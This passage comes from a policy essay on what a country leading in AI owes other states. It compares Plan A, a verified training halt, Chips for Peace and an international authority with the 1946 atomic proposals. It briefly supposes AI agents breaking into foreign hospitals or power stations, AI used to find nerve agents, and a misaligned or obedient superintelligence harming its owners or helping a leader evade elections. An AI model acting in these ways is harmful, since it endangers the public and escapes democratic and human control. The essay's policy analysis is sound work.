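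A country's duty to keep its promises to an ally doesn't depend on how dangerous a technology is or who possesses it, since a promise binds a weak country as much as a strong one. A large lead mainly makes the promise more tempting to break. The United States could abandon its wartime promises to Britain partly because the British could not get the information elsewhere.

Disclosure has become less necessary for models that anyone can download and more necessary for those kept private. A government can download Kimi and test what it can do without asking Moonshot, but it can't do that with a model inside an American laboratory. While that model stays private, its developer alone has its capabilities and much of the knowledge about it. Outsiders have a claim to know that such a model exists, roughly what it can do and what went wrong in testing. They could learn all of this without receiving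 the weights, just as Bohr and Stimson wanted to tell Moscow about the bomb without handing over its design.

A duty to share benefits requires a lead, because a country can't owe help that others could give just as well. Open-weight models have weakened this duty by giving people an alternative. Mozilla reports that farmers in East Africa photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on the phone. They don't need anyone's permission to use it. The most capable models need far more computing power, which the United States is much better able to provide than other countries. It would also give up less by helping than it would have in 1946, since it could lend computing time to a foreign hospital and later withdraw it, but could not have taken back a reactor's plutonium. Pettit would object that the hospital would then depend on American goodwill. Supplying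 the hospital's country with its own chips would leave it freer, but would require the United States to give up more.

The duty to share control of the technology has changed most since 1946. The United States alone could then have put every atomic bomb in the world under an international authority. It cannot do this with AI, because rivals have models almost as good and thousands of people have copies. Outsiders such as Brazil or Kenya may still be subject to unchecked power. The presence of a second powerful country may let them bargain, but it does not make them free. The United States therefore has a duty to seek common rules with its rivals and be bound by them itself. If AI research gave it sole possession of superintelligence, it would again have a duty to put the technology under international control, at a time when it least needed other countries' agreement.

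### Whether close rivals lessen the duty

An American official might reply that a state with close rivals owes less, because its restraint achieves less. Suppose the United States stopped improving its models for six months while a rival three months behind carried on. The rival would catch up after three months and then move ahead. The pause would delay the danger by only three months, and the United States would lose its lead. A country twenty years ahead could delay the danger by the full six months and keep its lead.

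Goodin's principle partly supports this objection, because outsiders depend less on the choices of a leader that has close rivals. But the objection assumes that the rival does not slow down when the leader does. A company that learns partly by studying better models would have less to learn from if the leader slowed down, so the three months would be an underestimate.

The argument applies only to dangers that a rival would create anyway. If an American AI agent breaks into a foreign hospital's computers, Americans would have prevented all of that harm by taking more care, whatever Chinese companies were doing. Close rivals therefore weaken the case for the United States to stop development alone, but they don't excuse careless testing or attacks.

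The objection also does not apply to a pause that both countries observe, which would gain the full six months. A narrow lead should make such an agreement easier to reach, because having no agreement is worth less to a leader whose rival will soon catch up. In the earlier example, a working agreement was worth 100, betrayal was worth minus 100, and each side put the chance of the other keeping its word at 60 per cent. The expected value of signing was therefore 20, so American officials who valued having no agreement at 50 refused. If a shorter lead cut that value to 10, they would sign.

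A narrow lead also makes cheating more dangerous. Four months of secret work could put a rival ahead if it started three months behind, but not if it started twenty years behind. If the loss from betrayal were 200 instead of 100, signing would be worth 60 − 80 = −20, and the Americans would refuse again. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which races between closely matched competitors are also particularly dangerous. A narrow lead therefore helps a bargain only if inspectors can detect cheating before the cheating rival can get ahead.

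American compute may make this condition less strict for the United States. Parrack argues that the country can risk restraint because its real advantage is compute rather than a few months of research, and that a country with nine times its rival's compute would have a good chance of recovering from a betrayal. Parrack acknowledges that this could fail if, for example, export controls broke down or China pooled its compute when American companies could not.

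The same advantage would worry Beijing. If both countries stopped training and the agreement then collapsed, the United States would restart with far more computing sites than China, much as it would have kept Oak Ridge and Hanford if the transition proposed in 1946 had broken down. Chinese officials could fairly ask for something to offset this before stopping. In Hatz's account, Boudreaux and colleagues think a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance between them would be.

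## Proposals for what a state leading in AI should offer

Boudreaux and colleagues think a broad AI agreement needs an agreed balance between the major powers. Such a balance is central to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario six forecasters released in July 2026. In it, the United States and China make a deal, Plan A, in 2029, and superintelligence doesn't arrive until 2040. The forecasters recommend the deal but don't expect it. They put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 per cent, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with one of the forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo.

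Other writers have proposed a complete halt, a trade of benefits for restraint, or an international authority like the one the United States proposed in 1946. By December 2026 no government had offered anything as demanding as these.

### Plan A: slower development in public

Under Plan A, each country would first declare its AI chips. Companies everywhere would then stop new training runs while governments negotiated, according to *Executive summary*, by the blogger hardlyworking1. Training would resume under "total research transparency", meaning frontier companies would publish their algorithms and let outsiders examine their models. Each country would regulate its own companies, and other countries could check what those companies were doing.

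American companies would lose most of their research advantage, which is what the forecasters want. They expect dozens of companies around the world to reach the frontier, and they think this is safer than a race whose winner might be "a tiny group of people, or possibly just a single individual". Bohr also hoped that openness would prevent a secret race, but he did not suggest that the United States begin by publishing its methods.

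Kokotajlo thinks verification is feasible because about 99 per cent of the relevant compute sits in large data centres that governments could declare. He estimates that the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre. A secret project running on smuggled chips could not keep up with the public ones.

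He worries more about what would happen if the deal collapsed after several years. Countries would have kept building data centres, so the race would resume with ten or a hundred times as much compute and go much faster. The forecasters therefore want each side to be able to destroy whatever the other has built since signing. Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan would put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia.

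Unlike the 1946 plan, this proposal would restore the balance at signing if the deal failed, by destroying all compute added since then, which would suit the United States. If the United States had 9 units of compute and China had 1 at signing, and they had 90 and 40 when the deal failed, they would return to 9 and 1. China would lose all its gains in hardware but keep years of published American research. A Soviet government that had complied with the 1946 plan would have been left with much less after a breakdown.

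*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the scenario describes in detail how the United States and China could destroy each other's compute but barely explains how they would settle a disagreement before it came to that. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning after its release. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators do not. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout until Xi agrees to a ban in both countries. The essay doubts that a senior official in Washington or Beijing would put the national economy at a rival's mercy on those terms.

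One of the forecasters replied that they had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design, but thought even unstructured bargaining would be an improvement because everyone would know what was going on. Kokotajlo's model for this bargaining is the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials coordinated constantly without trusting each other. But the United States hid the atomic bomb from its Soviet ally throughout the war, which makes the comparison less encouraging. The forecaster is probably right that bargaining goes better when everyone is informed. But governments have to accept the deal first, and Baruch's experience suggests that they will look closely at who can punish them and who decides when to do so.

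The threat of destruction also has problems. Friedman argues that deliberately vulnerable data centres tempt a government to strike first or to overreact to a false alarm. Nuclear deterrence is more stable partly because some weapons would survive an attack and could be used to retaliate. According to the critical essay, radar can also detect missiles in the air, whereas experts would probably disagree about whether a rival was starting a dangerous burst of AI research. A country that depended less on AI might also gain by destroying everyone's compute. If, hypothetically, the loss cut American output by 40 per cent and Chinese output by 15 per cent, a Chinese government that cared mainly about relative power could consider that a gain.

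Ordinary people would bear a different risk, which is surveillance. The critical essay points out that governments would have physical access to nearly all AI processing at a time when most work ran through AI. The plan guarantees that companies will keep no record of consumers' conversations on 100,000 chips' worth of compute, but it offers no such protection on another 100 billion chips' worth. The forecaster who replied said that the plan would still work with a much larger protected share. If so, that share should be larger, since a government that owes its first duty to its own citizens needs a strong reason to watch them this closely.

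### A verified halt

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose stopping the race to superintelligence instead of slowing it. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers have long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Their draft agreement would postpone superintelligence until developers could build it safely, potentially for decades, while people kept using existing AI.

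The draft limits training by the total number of arithmetical operations it takes, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations):

- **Above 10²⁴ FLOP:** training is illegal.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP:** developers need approval, and inspectors monitor the training.
- **Below 10²² FLOP:** developers need no permission.

These limits are strict. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times what they would allow, and the model was already behind the frontier when Scher and colleagues wrote.

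Governments would find existing chips, track new ones, and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s outside a monitored site. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, but training typically achieves about half of that, so 16 chips would do about 8 × 10¹⁵. They would reach the lower limit in two weeks and the upper one in four years. A small company could therefore break the monitoring rule unnoticed but would struggle to train anything near the frontier.

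The chip rule works like the consultants' ban on national uranium mines. An inspector who finds a hundred chips in an undeclared warehouse does not need to work out what they are for, because keeping them there is itself a violation. The rule would therefore need less intrusive inspection than one that allowed large private clusters only for harmless purposes.

Research is harder to police. Better algorithms let developers train stronger models with the same number of operations, so Scher and colleagues would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence. They would enforce the ban by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. Such enforcement is much closer to the inspection that the 1946 consultants thought Americans would find obnoxious. Plan A avoids the problem by publishing research instead of banning it, but anyone running a secret project could then read the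 results.

Over time, hidden chips would also pose a greater risk under prohibition than under publication. Suppose that 1 per cent of the world's compute stays hidden, and that a dangerous training run needs a tenth of the world's compute for three months. The hidden chips would take 30 months to complete the run. By then the public projects under Plan A would be well ahead, whereas under a halt the cheat would have the strongest AI in the world. The danger would not grow for ever, because the hidden chips would eventually wear out and governments would be tracking their replacements. But if a halt is to last decades, governments must find nearly every large stock of chips in its first few years.

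An executive council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Neither could outvote the other, so each would have something like the veto that Baruch wanted to remove. This is sensible for their dealings with each other. Acheson had argued that only war could stop a great power that broke an atomic treaty, whatever the voting rules, and Scher and colleagues accordingly support each government's own efforts to check on the other. They list export controls, sanctions and, if necessary, disruption of the offending project as measures against everyone else.

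Other countries could join, but two governments would have written the rules and could enforce them on countries that had no vote. This would fail Pettit's test as plainly as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does. Scher and colleagues defend the small council by arguing that fewer members can change the rules faster. The argument has some force for a technology that may improve greatly in a year, but it would also justify leaving Brazil and India out indefinitely.

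The researchers acknowledge that a halt would give up the American technological lead, though not at once. If existing models stayed in use, American companies would still have the best ones, and Chinese companies could not train better ones to catch up. Beijing might therefore see a halt much as India saw the Non-Proliferation Treaty's cut-off date of 1967. The United States, however, would lose the chance to extend its lead with its much larger stock of compute.

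### Benefits in return for restraint

Neither of these deals gives most countries much reason to join beyond their own safety. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) proposes a more attractive one, modeled on Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech. The United States and its democratic allies would regulate their own frontier AI, share the benefits of safe systems with other countries, and cooperate to stop outsiders from undercutting these commitments. They could stop outsiders because they and their companies control most of the supply of advanced chips.

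O'Keefe's scheme begins with restraint by the leading states, whereas Eisenhower's began with a small gift of uranium and left the United States free to expand its nuclear arsenal. O'Keefe also offers a better benefit, computing time, because a supplier can cut it off but can't take back plutonium. But a club led by the United States would decide which customers had misused their computing time.

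American policy since then has kept parts of this scheme, but not the part that would restrain the United States. In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a rule that divided the world into three groups. As the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it, close allies would face almost no restrictions on advanced chips, countries under arms embargoes would face the tightest, and most of the world would fall in between. Before the rule took effect, the Trump administration signalled that it would repeal it and seek a simpler one.

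In June 2026 an American official, Jacob Helberg, presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity at a summit of the Pax Silica partnership. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Helberg urged governments to see AI more as an opportunity than as something to restrict, and offered partnerships among free-market economies. These partnerships may bring real benefits to countries that take part. But joining gives a country access to the technology without making the country safer, because it comes with no promise that American companies will test their models more carefully or train them more slowly.

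Chips are also losing some of their value as an inducement to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it could buy under licence, because it was building its own industry (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He thought China's industry was probably many years behind. If that is right, China is accepting slower progress to avoid depending on the United States. An offer of chips is worth little to a government that expects to lose access to them in the next dispute, and it will be worth less each year as Chinese factories improve. Poorer countries with no chip industry have much more to gain from such an offer.

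### An international authority for AI

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compared the weaknesses of several ways to govern a powerful technology. They concluded that leaving governance to companies and professional norms reduces some risks but fails when someone can gain more from a harmful act than they lose in reputation. They describe how a small drug company in North Carolina used AI to search for poisonous molecules and found 40,000 candidates in a few hours, including the nerve agent VX.

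For technologies with serious military uses, they found only one international arrangement with a strong record: stopping the spread of the technology and agreeing on norms for its use. They also considered an international monopoly, which would be closer to the 1946 plan. One later proposal would let only a consortium of countries develop the most advanced AI. Another would give an international organisation control of compute. Its early decision-making would follow that of the European Coal and Steel Community, through which France, West Germany and four neighbours pooled two industries needed for war in the 1950s.

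Guerreschi leads a coalition that named its campaign after Baruch. It hopes to persuade a dozen people who could persuade Trump to take the lead on a treaty with China. Baruch's name may help persuade an American president, but it is a strange choice for a proposal to China, because the Soviets remembered the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve the American monopoly.

The consultants' case for ownership applies quite well to the largest data centres but poorly to small systems. For example, an authority that owned every frontier data centre would not have noticed the search for poisons in North Carolina, which used a small system.

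The American government would also have to take or buy the data centres from private companies. The authority might become the sole possessor of superintelligence. Strategic balance might then fail, because members might be unable to match a superintelligence, and whoever controlled its staff could dominate them all. Plan A favours many companies in many countries largely for this reason.

| | Plan A | Verified halt | Chips for Peace | International authority |
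|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the leader gives up, and when | Secrecy about research, after an initial pause | New frontier training, as soon as the limits apply | Some freedom at home, from the start; some of its compute | Ownership of frontier data centres, probably in stages |
| What others reveal, and when | Their chips first, then their research | Their chips first, then their use of them and their research | Enough to qualify for benefits | Their chips and data centres |
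| Who decides | National regulators; governments bargain over disputes | A council that starts with the United States and China | The United States and its allies | An international body |
| What others gain | A chance to catch up, and a slower race | More time, and continued use of existing AI | Access to chips and AI services | A share of control and benefits |
| If it breaks down | Each side destroys the other's new compute; published research stays public | The United States restarts with far more compute | The United States keeps its chips and can cut others off | Whoever hosts the data centres can seize them |

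China would gain most from Plan A, because the published research would remain available if the plan broke down. Chips for Peace would offer more to countries with no prospect of building frontier AI, but it would leave out China, whose restraint the United States most needs. For Americans, Chips for Peace is the safest choice if others cheat, but a Chinese company could still build whatever American regulators had forbidden.

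A halt would be the quickest to start, since companies can stop training in a day, while an international authority would take at least several years to set up. The proposals can also be combined. Plan A starts with a short halt, and Scher and colleagues would offer access to AI infrastructure to countries that joined their halt.

### The case for keeping the lead

The Trump administration prefers to stay ahead. Bessent has called a technological lead the best defence against Chinese models that attackers use to break into computers. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump agreed to a system of alerts with China in September 2026 but was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In mid-November the Commerce Department tightened controls on advanced chips, including those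 that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres.

Several good reasons support this position. A government cannot yet be sure of detecting a rival's secret training run, so an American company that slowed down might lose. Once researchers have published a method, nobody can withdraw it. A leading country can also give up part of its lead to work on safety without falling behind. American voters, unlike the Chinese public, can remove a government that misuses AI. Kennan would have recognised all of these as reasons for an agent to protect its client.

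The argument that a lead gives developers time for safety work depends on how long the lead is. A lead of three months, Raschka's figure, would give them three months at most. Kokotajlo thinks aligning superintelligence, which means making it reliably pursue what its developers intend, will take more than a year and perhaps more than a decade. Plan A's forecasters also doubt that the winner of a race would slow down voluntarily. AI systems doing research at great speed might complete years of safety work in three months, but the people relying on that work would have to trust those systems before anyone had finished working out how to make them trustworthy.

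Kokotajlo points out that AI is a greater danger to the country that owns it than the bomb was, which changes Kennan's calculation. An American bomb was very unlikely to strike Americans, and no president could have used the arsenal to become a dictator. A misaligned superintelligence could harm its owners first, and an obedient one could help a president avoid elections. A government that cares only about its own citizens therefore has more reason to accept limits on AI than Truman had to accept limits on the bomb. How much more depends on how likely misalignment is. Kokotajlo thinks it is more likely than not under current conditions, but many people in the industry disagree.

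Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now in charge of AI at Meta, made a more careful version of the case in 2025. They wanted the United States to remain competitive and to keep advanced chips away from terrorists. But they warned against trying to turn its lead into sole possession of superintelligence, because rivals would sabotage the attempt, first with cyberattacks and perhaps eventually by bombing data centres. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction and thought it could be stable if governments worked to maintain it. They suggested spelling out in advance how each side would respond to provocations, building data centres far from cities, and letting rivals see some of what happened inside them.

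Russell wanted the country with the monopoly to threaten a country trying to catch up, whereas here the country that is behind threatens the leader. That threat would restrain the leader even if it recognised no duty to others. But sabotage works only if the rival notices the dangerous project in time, and the critical essay's point about radar applies here too. A nervous Chinese government might attack an ordinary training run, or miss a dangerous one because a company had kept it private. Plan A would create a similar threat by agreement and provide the information needed to use it sensibly.

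The three writers' advice is therefore less of an alternative to agreements than it appears. An American government that followed it would stay ahead but would also have to show China more of what its companies were doing. The Trump administration has taken up the part about staying ahead.

Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected "a globalist scheme of control", according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. This is a strong objection to an international authority, because Americans could not vote it out. It hardly applies to Plan A, under which American regulators would govern American companies, and it does not apply to a two-member council on which the United States could block any change it disliked.

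### What governments had offered by December 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments should discuss AI (Zhu 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*). Semafor reported that Bessent said the talks were meant to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The two leaders could easily agree on this because it restrained neither of them. The United States and the Soviet Union shared the same interest when they began negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

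In September the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They did not say what would count as an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. The White House said both had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, but the Chinese announcement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), used "AI" throughout.

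An incident channel could still be useful. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power station, a prompt call might prevent retaliation. The channel would be closer to what Bohr and Stimson wanted, which was to tell Moscow about the bomb, than to the control plans that followed. But each country would have a duty to inform the other, and nobody has defined that duty. Bessent also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

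According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November that AI should not launch major military operations without a human involved. This sounds like the most substantial commitment so far, though *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how it will work. It would also be among the hardest promises to check, because an inspector would have to know a great deal about a missile to tell whether it needed human approval. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) judged that many AI agreements could be verifiable, but that detailed rules for mobile devices in sensitive areas, such as weapons, would face severe political obstacles.

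On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings of serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The American and Chinese governments did not sign.

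António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked countries on 23 November to develop a global AI framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a Manchester Compact on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says Britain will pursue it while it presides over the G20 in 2027.

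| Offer | Main content | Does it bind the United States? |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September | Talks, and warnings of undefined incidents | Only to talk and to maintain a channel |
| US–China military understanding, November | A human takes part in major military decisions | Politically, with no way to check |
| Paris Call, November | Some outside testing; shared warnings | No, though some leading American companies signed |
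| UN Secretary-General's appeal, November | A global framework within a year | No |
| Manchester Compact, proposed in November | Oversight, disclosure and independent checks | No; governments have yet to agree a text |

None of these proposals would make the leading state stop, slow down or open a laboratory to inspection. The United States has also tried to prevent stronger ones. Before the G20 summit planned for Miami in December, a White House official said Washington would press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*). In 1946 the American government at least proposed a treaty that would have bound the United States, even if many officials expected Moscow to refuse. It has offered China less in 2026 but may be more sincere, since it has little to gain if China refuses to hold talks or answer a hotline.

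In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) favor small steps. They want the dialogue to remain a technical exchange about shared dangers such as cyberattacks and unreliable AI, without negotiations or any discussion of export controls. Each side should send technical experts as well as senior officials, because a 2024 meeting in Geneva stalled. Such talks can continue when relations are bad, and neither side would be embarrassed if they failed.

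They may also be too slow. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the same dialogue to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI's abilities and to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. This would not commit either government to a limit, but it would give a later president the option of one. The preparation matters because equipment for checking chips takes time to design and test. A government that keeps its lead because verification is not ready has a particular obligation to help make it ready, since it could otherwise use the same excuse indefinitely.

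### Company proposals that a state could make binding

Some of the companies have gone further than their governments. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI's capabilities. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on a series of rising limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards were adequate.

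A single company can't slow the field by much. The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. Competitors carry on, and a company can drop its promise whenever keeping it becomes expensive. IFP reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the American government in July to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination.

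The government could require every American developer to observe Amodei's waiting period, and could lengthen it. It could also let outside testers decide whether a company had met Altman and Brockman's conditions, since a company that judges its own safeguards is like a trustee who answers to no court. Companies could then be careful without losing business to less careful competitors.

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate at home first and then invite China to match it. One rule on the forecasters' list would make companies use 80 per cent of their compute to serve customers, leaving 20 per cent for research. If the United States has nine times as much compute as China, a fifth of American compute is still 1.8 times China's total. American companies could therefore obey the rule for a while and still have more compute for research than Chinese companies, even if China ignored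 it. Kokotajlo expects the rule to slow China as well, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models.

The main uncertainty is whether serving customers can be separated from research, since a company could sell computing time to an affiliate that used it for experiments. Auditors would have to check what the chips were being used for. American regulators could develop those checks on American companies and then show Chinese officials how the checks work, before either country had promised the other anything.
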